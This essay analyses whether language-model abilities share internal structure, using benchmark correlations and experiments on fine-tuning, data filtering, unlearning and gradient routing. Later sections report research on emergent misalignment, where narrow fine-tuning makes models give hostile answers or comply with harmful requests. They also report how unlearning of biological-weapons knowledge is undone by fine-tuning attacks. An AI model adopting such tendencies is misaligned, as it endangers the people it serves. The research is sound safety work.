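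BPC also leaves out the tools that many systems now depend on. A search engine can make a system much more capable without changing the BPC of the model inside it. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, extend code length to whole systems by counting the bits a receiver needs when it can decode with the system's tools, documents and search procedures. The value of a tool is then the average number of bits it saves. In five small experiments, on data including chess moves, protein sequences and questions answered using retrieved documents, access to such resources shortened the code.

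## From shared structure inside a model to correlation between models

Even if compression leads networks to reuse structure and better compression raises benchmark scores, it doesn't follow that the scores correlate because of reuse. Structure is shared within a single network, while a correlation between scores depends on how networks differ. A component that is equally good in every network can't make one network score higher than another, however many abilities depend on it. Networks can also differ in ways that raise all their scores at once, even if no two abilities share a component.

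### Three toy populations

Imagine a large population of models, each with a score on ability A and a score on ability B. In a "shared-component" population, both abilities depend on one component. Its quality S varies between models with variance 3, and each score also contains its own unrelated noise, a or b, with variance 1:

A = S + a, and B = S + b.

Each score has a variance of 3 + 1 = 4. The scores vary together only through S, so their covariance is 3 and their correlation is 3/4, or 0.75.

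In a "compute-driven" population, A and B depend on separate components with nothing in common. Some developers have larger training budgets than others, though, and more computation (usually called compute) improves both components. Write C for this improvement, again with variance 3:

A = C + a, and B = C + b.

The correlation is again 0.75. Only the letter has changed, so no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two populations, even with millions of models. With more benchmarks, a factor analysis would find the same general factor in both.

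In a "uniform-component" population, apart from noise, both abilities depend entirely on one component, and every model has an equally good copy of it. S is therefore constant and adds no variance. The models differ only in the noise terms a and b, which are unrelated, so the correlation is zero. Damaging the component in any of these models would still ruin both abilities.

The correlation also depends on how varied the models are. If the common term, S or C, has variance V, the correlation is V/(V + 1). Reducing V from 3 to 1 lowers the correlation from 0.75 to 0.5 without any change in how the models work internally. For example, Epoch AI's data for one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart rank similarly on almost any test. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, which might rank differently from one test to the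 next.

### Equal compute and changes to the data

Comparing models trained with equal compute can distinguish shared components from common budgets. In the compute-driven population, C is then constant, so the correlation falls to zero. In the shared-component population, the correlation stays at 0.75 as long as S does not depend on compute.

But S probably does depend on compute, since the compression explanation implies that more training improves the shared structure. If compute alone determined S, the correlation at equal compute would be zero even if A and B shared everything except noise. A correlation that persists at equal compute could still come from another common cause, such as better-filtered training text. Comparing models at equal compute can therefore show whether compute is the only source of the correlation, but it can't identify the other sources.

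A more direct test is to change the data for one ability. A developer could train two otherwise identical models, one with more data for A, and measure B in both. In the compute-driven population, B would stay the same. If A and B share a component, B would improve to the extent that the extra data improve that component. The test works even in the uniform-component population, where the correlation does not reveal the shared component.

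An improvement in B is more informative than no change, because the extra data might improve only the parts of A that B doesn't share. If the training budget is fixed and data for A replace data for B, B may get worse simply because the model trained on less data for it.

### Why compression scores fit both explanations

The correlation between bits per character (BPC) and benchmark scores can't settle the question. Suppose predicting some text draws equally on A and B, so that a model's compression improves in line with (A + B)/2. Compression then correlates perfectly with the average score in all three populations, even the uniform-component one, where A and B are unrelated. In both the shared-component and the compute-driven populations, it also has a correlation of 0.94 with each ability.

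Either way, we would therefore expect the correlation of −0.93 that Huang and colleagues found between BPC and average scores. We would also expect the correlation to be stronger when the text and the benchmark come from the same area, as they found, because developers differ in how much text of each kind they use.

### How much correlation scale can produce

If a common cause accounts for a share R²_A of the variance in A and R²_B of the variance in B, and nothing else connects them, then for linear effects in the same direction

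correlation = √(R²_A × R²_B).

In the compute-driven population both shares are 0.75, so the correlation is 0.75. In real data the shares are often unequal. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) reports that the logarithm of model size explains 81% of the variance in factual knowledge and about 50% in linguistic competence. Size alone would then produce a correlation of √(0.81 × 0.50), or about 0.64, between the two.

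Training compute explains less of the variation in scores in a larger and more varied sample. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU examination. Compute explained 32% of the variation across all the models and 45% among those from ten major developers. If it explained as much of the variation on a second benchmark, compute alone would produce a correlation of 0.32 to 0.45 between the two, well below the 0.7 to 0.8 that studies often find.

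Compute is one of several common causes. Mertens and colleagues also estimated the effects of release date, which reflects methods the whole field adopts, and of the developer's own techniques and data. Together with compute, these factors explained 53% to 68% of the variation, depending on the sample. If they affected every benchmark in the same way, they could produce correlations of 0.53 to 0.68 without any shared structure inside the models.

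These causes do not affect every benchmark in the same way. On a test of hard mathematics problems, developers' own techniques mattered somewhat more. The efficiency gap between models near the top and bottom of the range was also much wider, at 186-fold compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro, after allowing for developer and date. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers targeted mathematics. The correlation these causes produce should therefore be somewhat below the ceiling.

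### Observational scaling laws

Scaling laws describe how a model's performance changes with its size, training data or compute. Researchers usually derive them by training a series of models, which is expensive. In 2024, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* used existing models instead. It combined benchmark scores into a few principal components and related each model's position on a component to its training compute C:

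position = θ × log C + ν

where θ and ν take different values for each family, such as the three sizes of Llama 2. To estimate C, Ruan and colleagues multiplied the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by 6.

Within each family with a consistent training method, the line fitted to the first component had an R² above 0.9. This is good evidence that compute raises scores together, but families often have only three to five members, and with so few points almost any steady rise fits a line well. Compute also acts on the whole network, so the result doesn't show whether it improves one part of the network or many separate parts.

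Differences between families are more informative. Some families reach the same position with much less compute than others. Ruan and colleagues fitted their method on 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2, and predicted how 30 larger ones would do on tasks such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Predictions from the components were much more accurate than predictions from compute, so scores on standard benchmarks contain information about other tasks that compute does not. Something besides compute connects the tasks, but that could just as easily be the quality of a family's training data as a component inside its models.

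The first three components together accounted for about 97% of the variance. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Both also generally rose with compute within a model family, so a common cause can produce more than one dimension of ability.

### Removing model size from the scores

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to separate scale from ability statistically. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns suspected that the general factor in earlier studies largely measured model size.

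The data were the scores of 4,395 public models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical expressions and tracking shuffled objects. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters n:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(log n − β)))

where c is the score from guessing, β sets the size at which scores rise fastest, and α sets how steep the rise is. The curves explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the task. Kearns then subtracted each predicted score from the actual one and correlated what was left.

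The mean rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The largest eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the main common dimension, fell by about a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. Some pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated, but most of the correlation remained.

Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale. Two models with 7 billion parameters may have trained on very different amounts of text, so some of the remaining 0.48 probably comes from compute. Many models on public leaderboards are also variants of one another, and Kearns removed only models with incomplete results. The tasks were all multiple-choice, so skill at that format could raise the correlations too.

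Kearns also draws a stronger conclusion, that the general factor found by Ilić and Gignac "is best explained as a proxy for model scale". An ordinary factor analysis of the scores gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the explained variance. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes model size as a cause of ability, that factor split into two large ones, which accounted for 41% and 36%.

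But the preferred analysis also transforms the scores to allow for the S-shaped curves. With this transformation alone, the two largest factors had 41% and 37%. The transformation therefore accounts for the split, and adding model size made almost no difference. The factors could also correlate with each other, so a general dimension might have remained in those correlations. Kearns notes that the method is observational and can't establish causes.

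Ilić and Gignac's data suggest a smaller role for size. According to Kearns, they found that parameter count explained 25% of the variance in their general factor. Since the average loading on that factor was 0.81, size would explain about 16% of the variance in a typical score. Controlling for size would lower their mean correlation only from 0.73 to about 0.68.

### The general factor over time

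Release date reflects several common causes, because newer models tend to have more compute, better data and better methods. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores were missing, and only 19 models had scores on all five main benchmarks. Release date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variance on these five. After Krakauer removed a linear trend over time from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between the benchmarks remained positive, with a mean of 0.71.

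Krakauer compares this 0.71 with a mean of 0.82 before the trend was removed, but the 0.82 appears to come from a different set of eight benchmarks. For five benchmarks with nearly equal loadings, a first component that explains 90% of the variance implies a mean correlation of about 0.87. Removing the time trend therefore lowered the correlation by about 0.16, not the 0.11 implied by Krakauer's comparison. Kearns happened to find the same drop after removing parameter count.

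The paper's counts of benchmarks and pairs are also inconsistent. It reports that all 28 correlations among six benchmarks are positive, but six benchmarks form only 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, while eight form 28. The text seems to have merged two sets, one with six benchmarks and one with eight. Every correlation is positive in both sets, but the lowest is 0.42 among the eight benchmarks and 0.04 among the six.

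The correlation of 0.04 is between HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, and MMLU-Pro. Krakauer suggests that coding and difficult general knowledge are nearly independent, but the evidence is weak. A pair of benchmarks needed only five models to be included, and only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks. With nine models, a correlation of 0.04 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.64 to 0.69.

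The choice of models probably explains much of the low correlation. Across the 19 models with scores on the five main benchmarks, which include the original MMLU, HumanEval's loading on the first component was among the highest. It dropped sharply when MMLU-Pro was added and the sample shrank to nine models. MMLU-Pro is a newer test, so these were mostly recent models, which tend to score close to HumanEval's ceiling. Their HumanEval scores therefore vary little, which could make the correlation low even if both tests depended on the same component.

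The same caution applies to the decline of the general factor. On the five main benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% for seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for seven released in the next six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising, and argues that models within a period are too close in time for the general trend to matter. But the earlier period was about twice as long, so its models had more time to diverge in compute and quality. As in the toy populations, a narrower range of compute and quality would lower the correlation even if the models worked the same way. Permutation tests, which shuffle the scores to test for chance results, confirmed the first component in both periods but never a second.

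Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as trade-offs between abilities, but removing the component would by itself produce negative correlations. When the loadings are nearly equal, the first component is close to a plain average, so removing it leaves roughly each model's deviations from its own average. These deviations sum to zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on at least one other. For five benchmarks with equally variable deviations, the mean correlation must be −1/4. The pattern of positive and negative pairs may still be meaningful. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated (0.59), as did school arithmetic and coding (0.53).

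### Similar budgets and different data

Enough public models exist to test whether abilities correlate across models trained with equal compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) assembled groups of at least eight open models at four compute budgets, with training compute in each group within 10% of the same amount, to study how reliably benchmarks separate models. One could use the same groups to measure correlations between abilities.

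The estimates would be rough. With eight models, an observed correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.95. Pooling the correlations from four such groups would narrow the interval to between 0.49 and 0.89 if the models were independent, but models from one developer usually aren't.

Unequal preparation for the tests would also distort the result. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models ranked quite differently on two tests of mathematical problem-solving, but much more consistently after each model had practised the task. Some models were apparently more familiar with one test than the other. Raw scores may therefore understate how closely the underlying abilities correlate.

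Models with similar budgets also differ in their training data. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded the design and training data of 92 base models and predicted their scores on 12 benchmarks. Predictions that used these details were 3% to 28% better, depending on the benchmark, than those based only on model size and the number of training tokens. The results also suggested a trade-off between language and coding tasks when code made up about 15% to 25% of the training text. A larger budget raises both abilities, but the choice of data can make them diverge.

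These comparisons are observational, so they can't show the effect of changing only the data. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, tested that effect by training models with 374 million parameters on mixtures of English and computer code, with five random starts for each mixture. In one version, code replaced up to 90% of the English in a fixed total of 132 billion tokens. In the other, they kept the amount of English fixed and added up to an equal amount of code. For comparison, they trained models on the same total amounts of English alone.

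They then tested the models on tasks other than coding. More code improved arithmetic and the ability to translate sentences into a formal notation, but it could harm performance on tasks that depend on grammar, word structure or knowledge of the world.

We would expect arithmetic to improve if it shares some structure with code, and a larger training budget can't explain the improvement when the total number of tokens is fixed. The harm is harder to interpret because, in that version, models trained on more code were also trained on less English. Small models may also have less room for separate skills than large ones. Still, the experiment suggests that some pairs of abilities share more structure than others, and that code has more in common with arithmetic than with general knowledge.

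### How much correlation is left to explain

Controlling for either parameter count or release date lowers the mean correlations from 0.64–0.87 to roughly 0.5–0.7. These measures therefore leave most of the correlation unexplained, and shared structure could account for some or all of the remainder.

The remainder may overstate the effect of sharing, because training data, developers' methods and preparation for benchmarks can also raise many scores at once. Mertens and colleagues' results imply that such common causes, together with compute, might alone produce a correlation of up to 0.68. The remainder may also understate the effect, because adjusting for scale removes any improvement that extra compute brings to a shared component. If compression creates common structure mainly as training budgets grow, the adjustment would remove much of its effect.

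The evidence is therefore compatible with sharing explaining almost none of the correlation or nearly all of it. Compression could account for only part of the effect of sharing, since a network's architecture or later tuning might also make abilities depend on the same component. The effect of code on arithmetic makes it unlikely that sharing contributes nothing for that pair, but we can't use an effect in one small model to calculate how much of the correlation across hundreds of large models sharing explains.

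## Whether targeted training can separate abilities

A developer can try to separate two abilities by improving one without the other, removing one from a model that already has both, or preventing one from forming. A method may succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, a model trained to stop answering questions about viruses may still contain facts that it would lack if it had never read about viruses.

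### Predictions from conditional code length

Let A be text that requires an ability the developer wants to keep, and B text that requires one the developer wants to change. The table gives invented values for K(B), the number of bits needed to describe B alone, and K(B | A), the number needed when A is available. The difference between them is the algorithmic mutual information of A and B.

| Kept (A) | Changed (B) | Bits for B alone | Bits for B given A |
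|---|---|---|---|
| British dates | American dates | 3,000 | 20 |
| Invoices | Physics problems | 15,000 | 6,000 |
| Biology | Medicine | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Locker numbers | Catalogue numbers | 10,300 | 10,000 |

If a developer removes B but keeps A, the model loses at most the bits in the last column, because it can work out the rest from A. It would therefore recover American dates almost at once, since one sentence in a prompt can explain that the month goes first. To recover the catalogue numbers, it would have to see nearly all of them again. Leaving B out of the training data has the same limits, because a model that has never seen an American date still learns the calendar from British ones.

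The last column depends on which ability the developer keeps. A program that solves physics problems already contains arithmetic, so adding arithmetic to it takes almost no extra bits, while adding physics to an arithmetic program takes thousands. A developer could therefore prevent a model from learning physics and leave its arithmetic intact, but could not remove arithmetic and keep the physics.

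The prediction is weaker for training that raises an ability. Training on ability A should affect ability B if it changes something both use, and should leave B alone if it only adds facts specific to A. But, as with British and American dates, code length does not determine whether the effect on B is good or bad.

The high values in the last column are also more reliable predictions than the low ones. A network trained only on A is the product of A and a short training program, so it can't contain appreciably more information about B than A does. However it is organised, it must get the 10,000 bits of catalogue numbers from another source. A low value means only that a short program could produce B from A. Gradient descent may have stored A in a form that doesn't allow this, and B would then still be hard to learn. The strong reading of compression pressure is therefore needed to predict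 that some abilities are hard to separate, but not to predict that others separate cleanly.

During relearning, the area between the loss curve and the final loss gives a rough estimate of how many bits the model had to acquire, as with the prequential code.

### Training on mathematics

Mathematics is a convenient test of whether developers can raise one ability alone, because software can check the answers. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of data, and developers usually do it in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, while in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts.

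Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two using the same mathematics problems and the same 14-billion-parameter base model. The supervised version learned from correct solutions written by a larger model. The table gives average scores on three groups of four benchmarks each.

| Benchmarks | Base model | Supervised | Reinforcement |
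|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for other reasoning after reinforcement learning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0%.)

Neither method raised only the mathematics scores. Reinforcement learning raised all three averages, while supervised training more than halved the scores on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

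Some of these changes are probably not changes in ability. On a planning test, the base model scored 10.7% and both trained models scored over 65%, which suggests that the base model often failed to answer in the required form. Without that test, the average for other reasoning is 36.6% for the base model, 37.5% after supervised training and 46.2% after reinforcement learning. The supervised model also fell from 35.7% to 2.3% on a test of recognising false statements, possibly in part because of the form of its answers.

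*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports a less favourable result for reinforcement learning. After training on mathematics, both kinds of model got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. Reinforcement learning caused a smaller decline, but its gains outside mathematics were limited.

The weak transfer from supervised training may also depend on when training stops. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reproduced the weak transfer after one pass through 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. When they continued for eight passes, scores on coding, science and instruction following first fell, then recovered, and ended above those of the base model.

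Ren and colleagues also varied what the solutions contained. One version kept only the final summary of each solution and left out the reasoning before it. Another replaced the mathematics problems with Countdown, a simple game of combining numbers to reach a target. The results for the 14-billion-parameter model were:

| Training data | Competition mathematics | Coding | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
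|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, full reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics, summaries only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Countdown, full reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Practising Countdown improved performance on graduate-level science more than mathematical summaries did, even though the two subjects have almost no facts in common. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learns procedures such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. This fits the conditional prediction, because a procedure that works in many subjects takes few extra bits to apply in a new one. But the base model may already have had these procedures and only learned to use them more often. In weaker models, the same data led to longer answers with little or no improvement.

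Training that spreads a useful procedure can also spread an unwanted one. Training on the full solutions also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, much more than training on the summaries did. The models' reasoning included justifications for complying, such as that the purpose was educational.

The direction of the spread also depends on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen model and a Gemma model, using the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. The Gemma model had already gone through instruction tuning and the Qwen model had not, so the difference could come from the models' design or from their earlier training.

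Cheng and colleagues explain such results by distinguishing the choice of a strategy from its execution. They sampled 16 answers from the Qwen model to each of 240 questions, before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. After training, 12.7% of answers used a strategy absent from the 16 earlier answers to the same question, though a larger sample might have included it.

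They then analysed a simplified model in which training on some problems changes the choice of strategy on similar ones. In the limit, the trained model keeps only the strategies that the training problems favour, in the same proportions as before:

chance of a valid strategy = P(favoured and valid) / P(favoured),

where P is the probability under the base model. Suppose the base model would choose strategies 1, 2 and 3 for a new problem with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the training favours 1 and 2. If the problem needs strategy 2, the chance of choosing it rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. If it needs strategy 3, the chance falls from 0.2 to zero. In this model, all tasks depend on a common way of choosing strategies, and for that very reason some abilities rise while others fall.

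Mathematics is therefore hard to improve without also improving other abilities, but this may not be true of every ability. Some gains stayed narrow. For example, the coding models scored above the compression line on only some tests, and Park's network learned about new cities through distances but could not use them in other tasks.

### Why narrow training spreads

The most detailed comparisons of narrow and general solutions concern a tendency rather than an ability. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it by training models on bad medical, financial and legal advice.

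A model could fit such data by giving bad advice only on the topic in question (the narrow solution) or on everything (the general solution). According to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that the general solution was more stable than the narrow one, and more efficient because it needed a smaller change to the parameters. An extra penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions suppressed the general solution, so that models could learn the narrow one. But after only a little further training without the penalty, the bad behaviour became general again.

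Changing how fast a model learns did not have the same effect as the penalty. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice using several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. No schedule let the model fit the advice equally well and behave clearly better elsewhere. They tested only one model and one dataset, so a narrow solution might be easier to reach in other cases.

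One reason comes from the minimum description length principle. The narrow solution needs an extra condition, such as "only in medicine", which takes bits to describe. By the rule that Marty and colleagues tested, the condition is worthwhile only if it saves more bits over all the training examples than it takes to describe. If every example is about medicine, the condition never improves a prediction, so it saves no bits however much bad medical advice there is. It does save bits if the training data also includes ordinary answers on other topics. In an invented example where the condition takes 200 bits to describe and saves 2 bits on each ordinary answer, it is worthwhile once there are more than 100 of these answers.

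Kaczér and colleagues tested several remedies, including mixing ordinary answers into the bad advice. They chose answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did, and added about 270 of them, which increased the training set by 5%. The table shows how often a model with 7 billion parameters gave coherent but harmful answers, as graded by a second model.

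| Training | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| Bad advice with a penalty for drift | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Bad advice with 5% selected answers | 1.5% | 52.4% |

The selected answers almost eliminated the general behaviour and left the narrow one intact. Results for code, law and security were similar, although each figure comes from a single training run. The penalty also weakened the narrow behaviour, and in another experiment it stopped the model from learning arithmetic with redefined symbols. The effects of narrow training may therefore spread because the data doesn't show where the behaviour should stop, and a developer can add that information with little effort.

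There is direct evidence that the narrow and general behaviours can depend on the same structure. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had a model read identical answers after a description of the speaker as reckless or careful. The description changed the model's activity in similar ways across four unrelated topics, including code. When Nadaf removed this part of the activity throughout fine-tuning on harmful data, general misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Its answers became more coherent, which suggests that the removal had not simply damaged the model. Removing a random part of the same size had no effect.

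Nadaf's experiment used only one model, and Kaczér and colleagues' results show that a model can learn the narrow behaviour without the general one. Two behaviours may therefore share a component by default but separate when the training data reward the model for distinguishing them.

The sharing is also uneven. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully and measured how far each was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activity. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful on prompts further from that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer of each model.

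Li and colleagues also compared the directions in which misalignment changed the models' activity. The directions for bad medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. A tendency that looks general in a model's behavior therefore may not have a single cause inside the network.

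### Filtering the training data

Before training begins, developers can remove text that would teach a model an unwanted ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The stricter of their two filters removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining.

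O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of questions about subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, a harmless substitute for more dangerous knowledge. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. The researchers found no loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

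The filtered models still resisted relearning after 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the relevant scientific text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models that had learned the material and then received safety training.

However, the filtered models could still use the missing facts when a prompt included them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each easy to answer from the summary of a scientific paper. Given the summary, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a passage and draw a conclusion from it. In terms of the table of code lengths, the summary supplied most of the bits that the filtered models lacked.

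A more precise filter does less damage to neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and removed from the training data either whole documents or only the tokens that a classifier had labelled as medical. Token filtering could remove a sentence on how a disease spreads from a news report about Syria and keep the rest.

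They measured the effect by calculating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as poorly as a filtered one. The largest model trained with medical tokens removed did no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing computation only about 30-fold. Both effects grew with model size.

The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other sciences or non-science subjects. One would expect this pattern if medicine shares some structure with biology and very little with physics or history.

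Some of the damage to biology came from the crudeness of the filter, though. Rathi and Radford compared filters that raised the loss on medical text by the same amount, and found that removing tokens harmed biology less than removing whole documents. If they had tested only document filtering, they would have overestimated how closely medicine and biology are linked. Filters that removed more text overall also made models worse at everything, as any large loss of training data would.

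### Unlearning and gradient routing

Removing an ability from a finished model, called unlearning, has proved much less durable. Some unlearning methods train the model to produce disordered activity when it reads about the unwanted subject, while leaving its activity on other text alone. They can lower test scores as much as filtering does, but O'Brien and colleagues note that at most a few hundred more training steps consistently undo them. Nadaf also failed in three attempts to edit misalignment out of a model's weights after fine-tuning.

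A model may relearn a removed ability quickly because it rebuilds the ability from parts it still uses for other things, or because the unlearning method only suppressed the ability and left its mechanism in place. Fast relearning alone therefore does not prove that the removed ability shares structure with the abilities that remain.

Training a model further on unrelated text can show whether it lacks certain facts or only cannot access them. O'Brien and colleagues did this with ordinary Wikipedia articles. The unlearned models soon answered the biology questions again, although the articles did not contain the answers. The filtered models did not improve at all. Unlearning must therefore have blocked access to the facts without removing them.

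Another test compares a model that has unlearned an ability with one that never had it. Both retain the same neighbouring abilities, so shared representations should help both equally. Rathi and Radford trained both kinds of model on medical text until they matched a model trained on unfiltered data. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model needed one-thirteenth as much text as the model trained with medical tokens removed, even though it started with a higher loss. Most of its advantage therefore came from medical knowledge that had survived unlearning.

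A model trained on data with medical documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much text as the unlearned model. The filter had left many medical passages in the remaining documents, so the filtered model still had some medical knowledge too. Both filtering and unlearning can leave knowledge in a model, to varying degrees.

Measuring how much sharing contributes would require comparing two models that both lack medical knowledge, only one of which has learned biology. If the model that had learned biology then learned medicine from less text, the difference would estimate how many bits biology saves. Neither study made this comparison. Their relearning results are good evidence that unlearning is incomplete, but they don't establish how much structure the subjects share.

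Gradient routing tries to avoid the problem by deciding in advance where in the network an ability will form. In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter. The method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) multiplies each example's gradient, the signal that determines how parameters change, by a set of numbers chosen for that example:

change from example i through connection e = αₑⁱ × the ordinary gradient.

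In most applications, αₑⁱ is either 1, which lets the signal through, or 0, which blocks it. The network computes its output as usual, so blocking affects only what it learns. For instance, a developer could let medical text change only one group of weights, then delete that group after training.

This confines only what the network learns from the labelled text. If medical questions also depend on arithmetic that the network learned from invoices, deleting the medical weights leaves that arithmetic in place. The deletion can at best remove the bits that medicine needs beyond everything else the model knows. Gradient routing therefore has the same limit as filtering. Its possible advantage over filtering, as Rathi and Radford point out, is that it should tolerate labelling mistakes better, because the network could learn which unlabelled text belongs with the labelled examples.

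### Knowledge and reasoning

Filtering succeeded with abilities that depend largely on particular facts, whereas training on mathematics affected many other tasks that need reasoning. Both results are consistent with the conditional prediction. A fact about one virus helps little in predicting text on other subjects, and text on other subjects contains few clues to that fact. Checking intermediate results, by contrast, is useful almost everywhere, and a model can learn to do it from many kinds of text.

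Filtering refutes the claim that correlated abilities can never be separated, but not the broader claim that compression leads abilities to depend on common structure. Ilić and Gignac found that scores in different fields of factual knowledge correlate almost perfectly across models, yet Rathi and Radford reduced performance in medicine to the level of guessing without measurably affecting the other sciences they tested. A high correlation between abilities across existing models therefore doesn't show whether changing the training data can separate them.

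But the compression explanation does not imply that arbitrary facts share structure. For abilities like recalling the catalogue numbers in the table, it predicts what the filtering experiments found, including the small loss in biology. A better test would be to filter out the training data for an ability that should take few extra bits to encode given what the model still learns. If a model with excellent arithmetic and no training on physics needed as much text to learn physics calculations as a model without arithmetic, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

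The reasoning would be circular if researchers called an ability knowledge-heavy because it separated cleanly from other abilities, and reasoning-heavy because it did not, since no result could then contradict the prediction. To avoid this, they need to estimate the conditional code length beforehand, for example by measuring how much training on biology lowers a small model's loss on medical text. They could then predict how much text a larger filtered model would need to learn medicine.

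The evidence on reasoning also comes from a different kind of experiment, in which Huan, Ren, Cheng and their colleagues tried to raise an ability rather than prevent one. Filtering mathematics out of pretraining might weaken reasoning in general, or might do little because programs, puzzles and legal arguments teach similar procedures. Ren and colleagues' result with Countdown makes the second outcome plausible, since training on even this simple game improved coding and science.

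Targeted training may affect tendencies differently from both knowledge and reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text. They speculate that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, which a model can show without any special knowledge.

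Many abilities that developers worry about combine facts with reasoning. Filtering can withhold the facts, but the model keeps the reasoning it needs to use them, so the protection lasts only while the facts are hard to supply. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding an unlearning method to filtering made models much worse at using dangerous passages in a prompt. None of their defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant passage.
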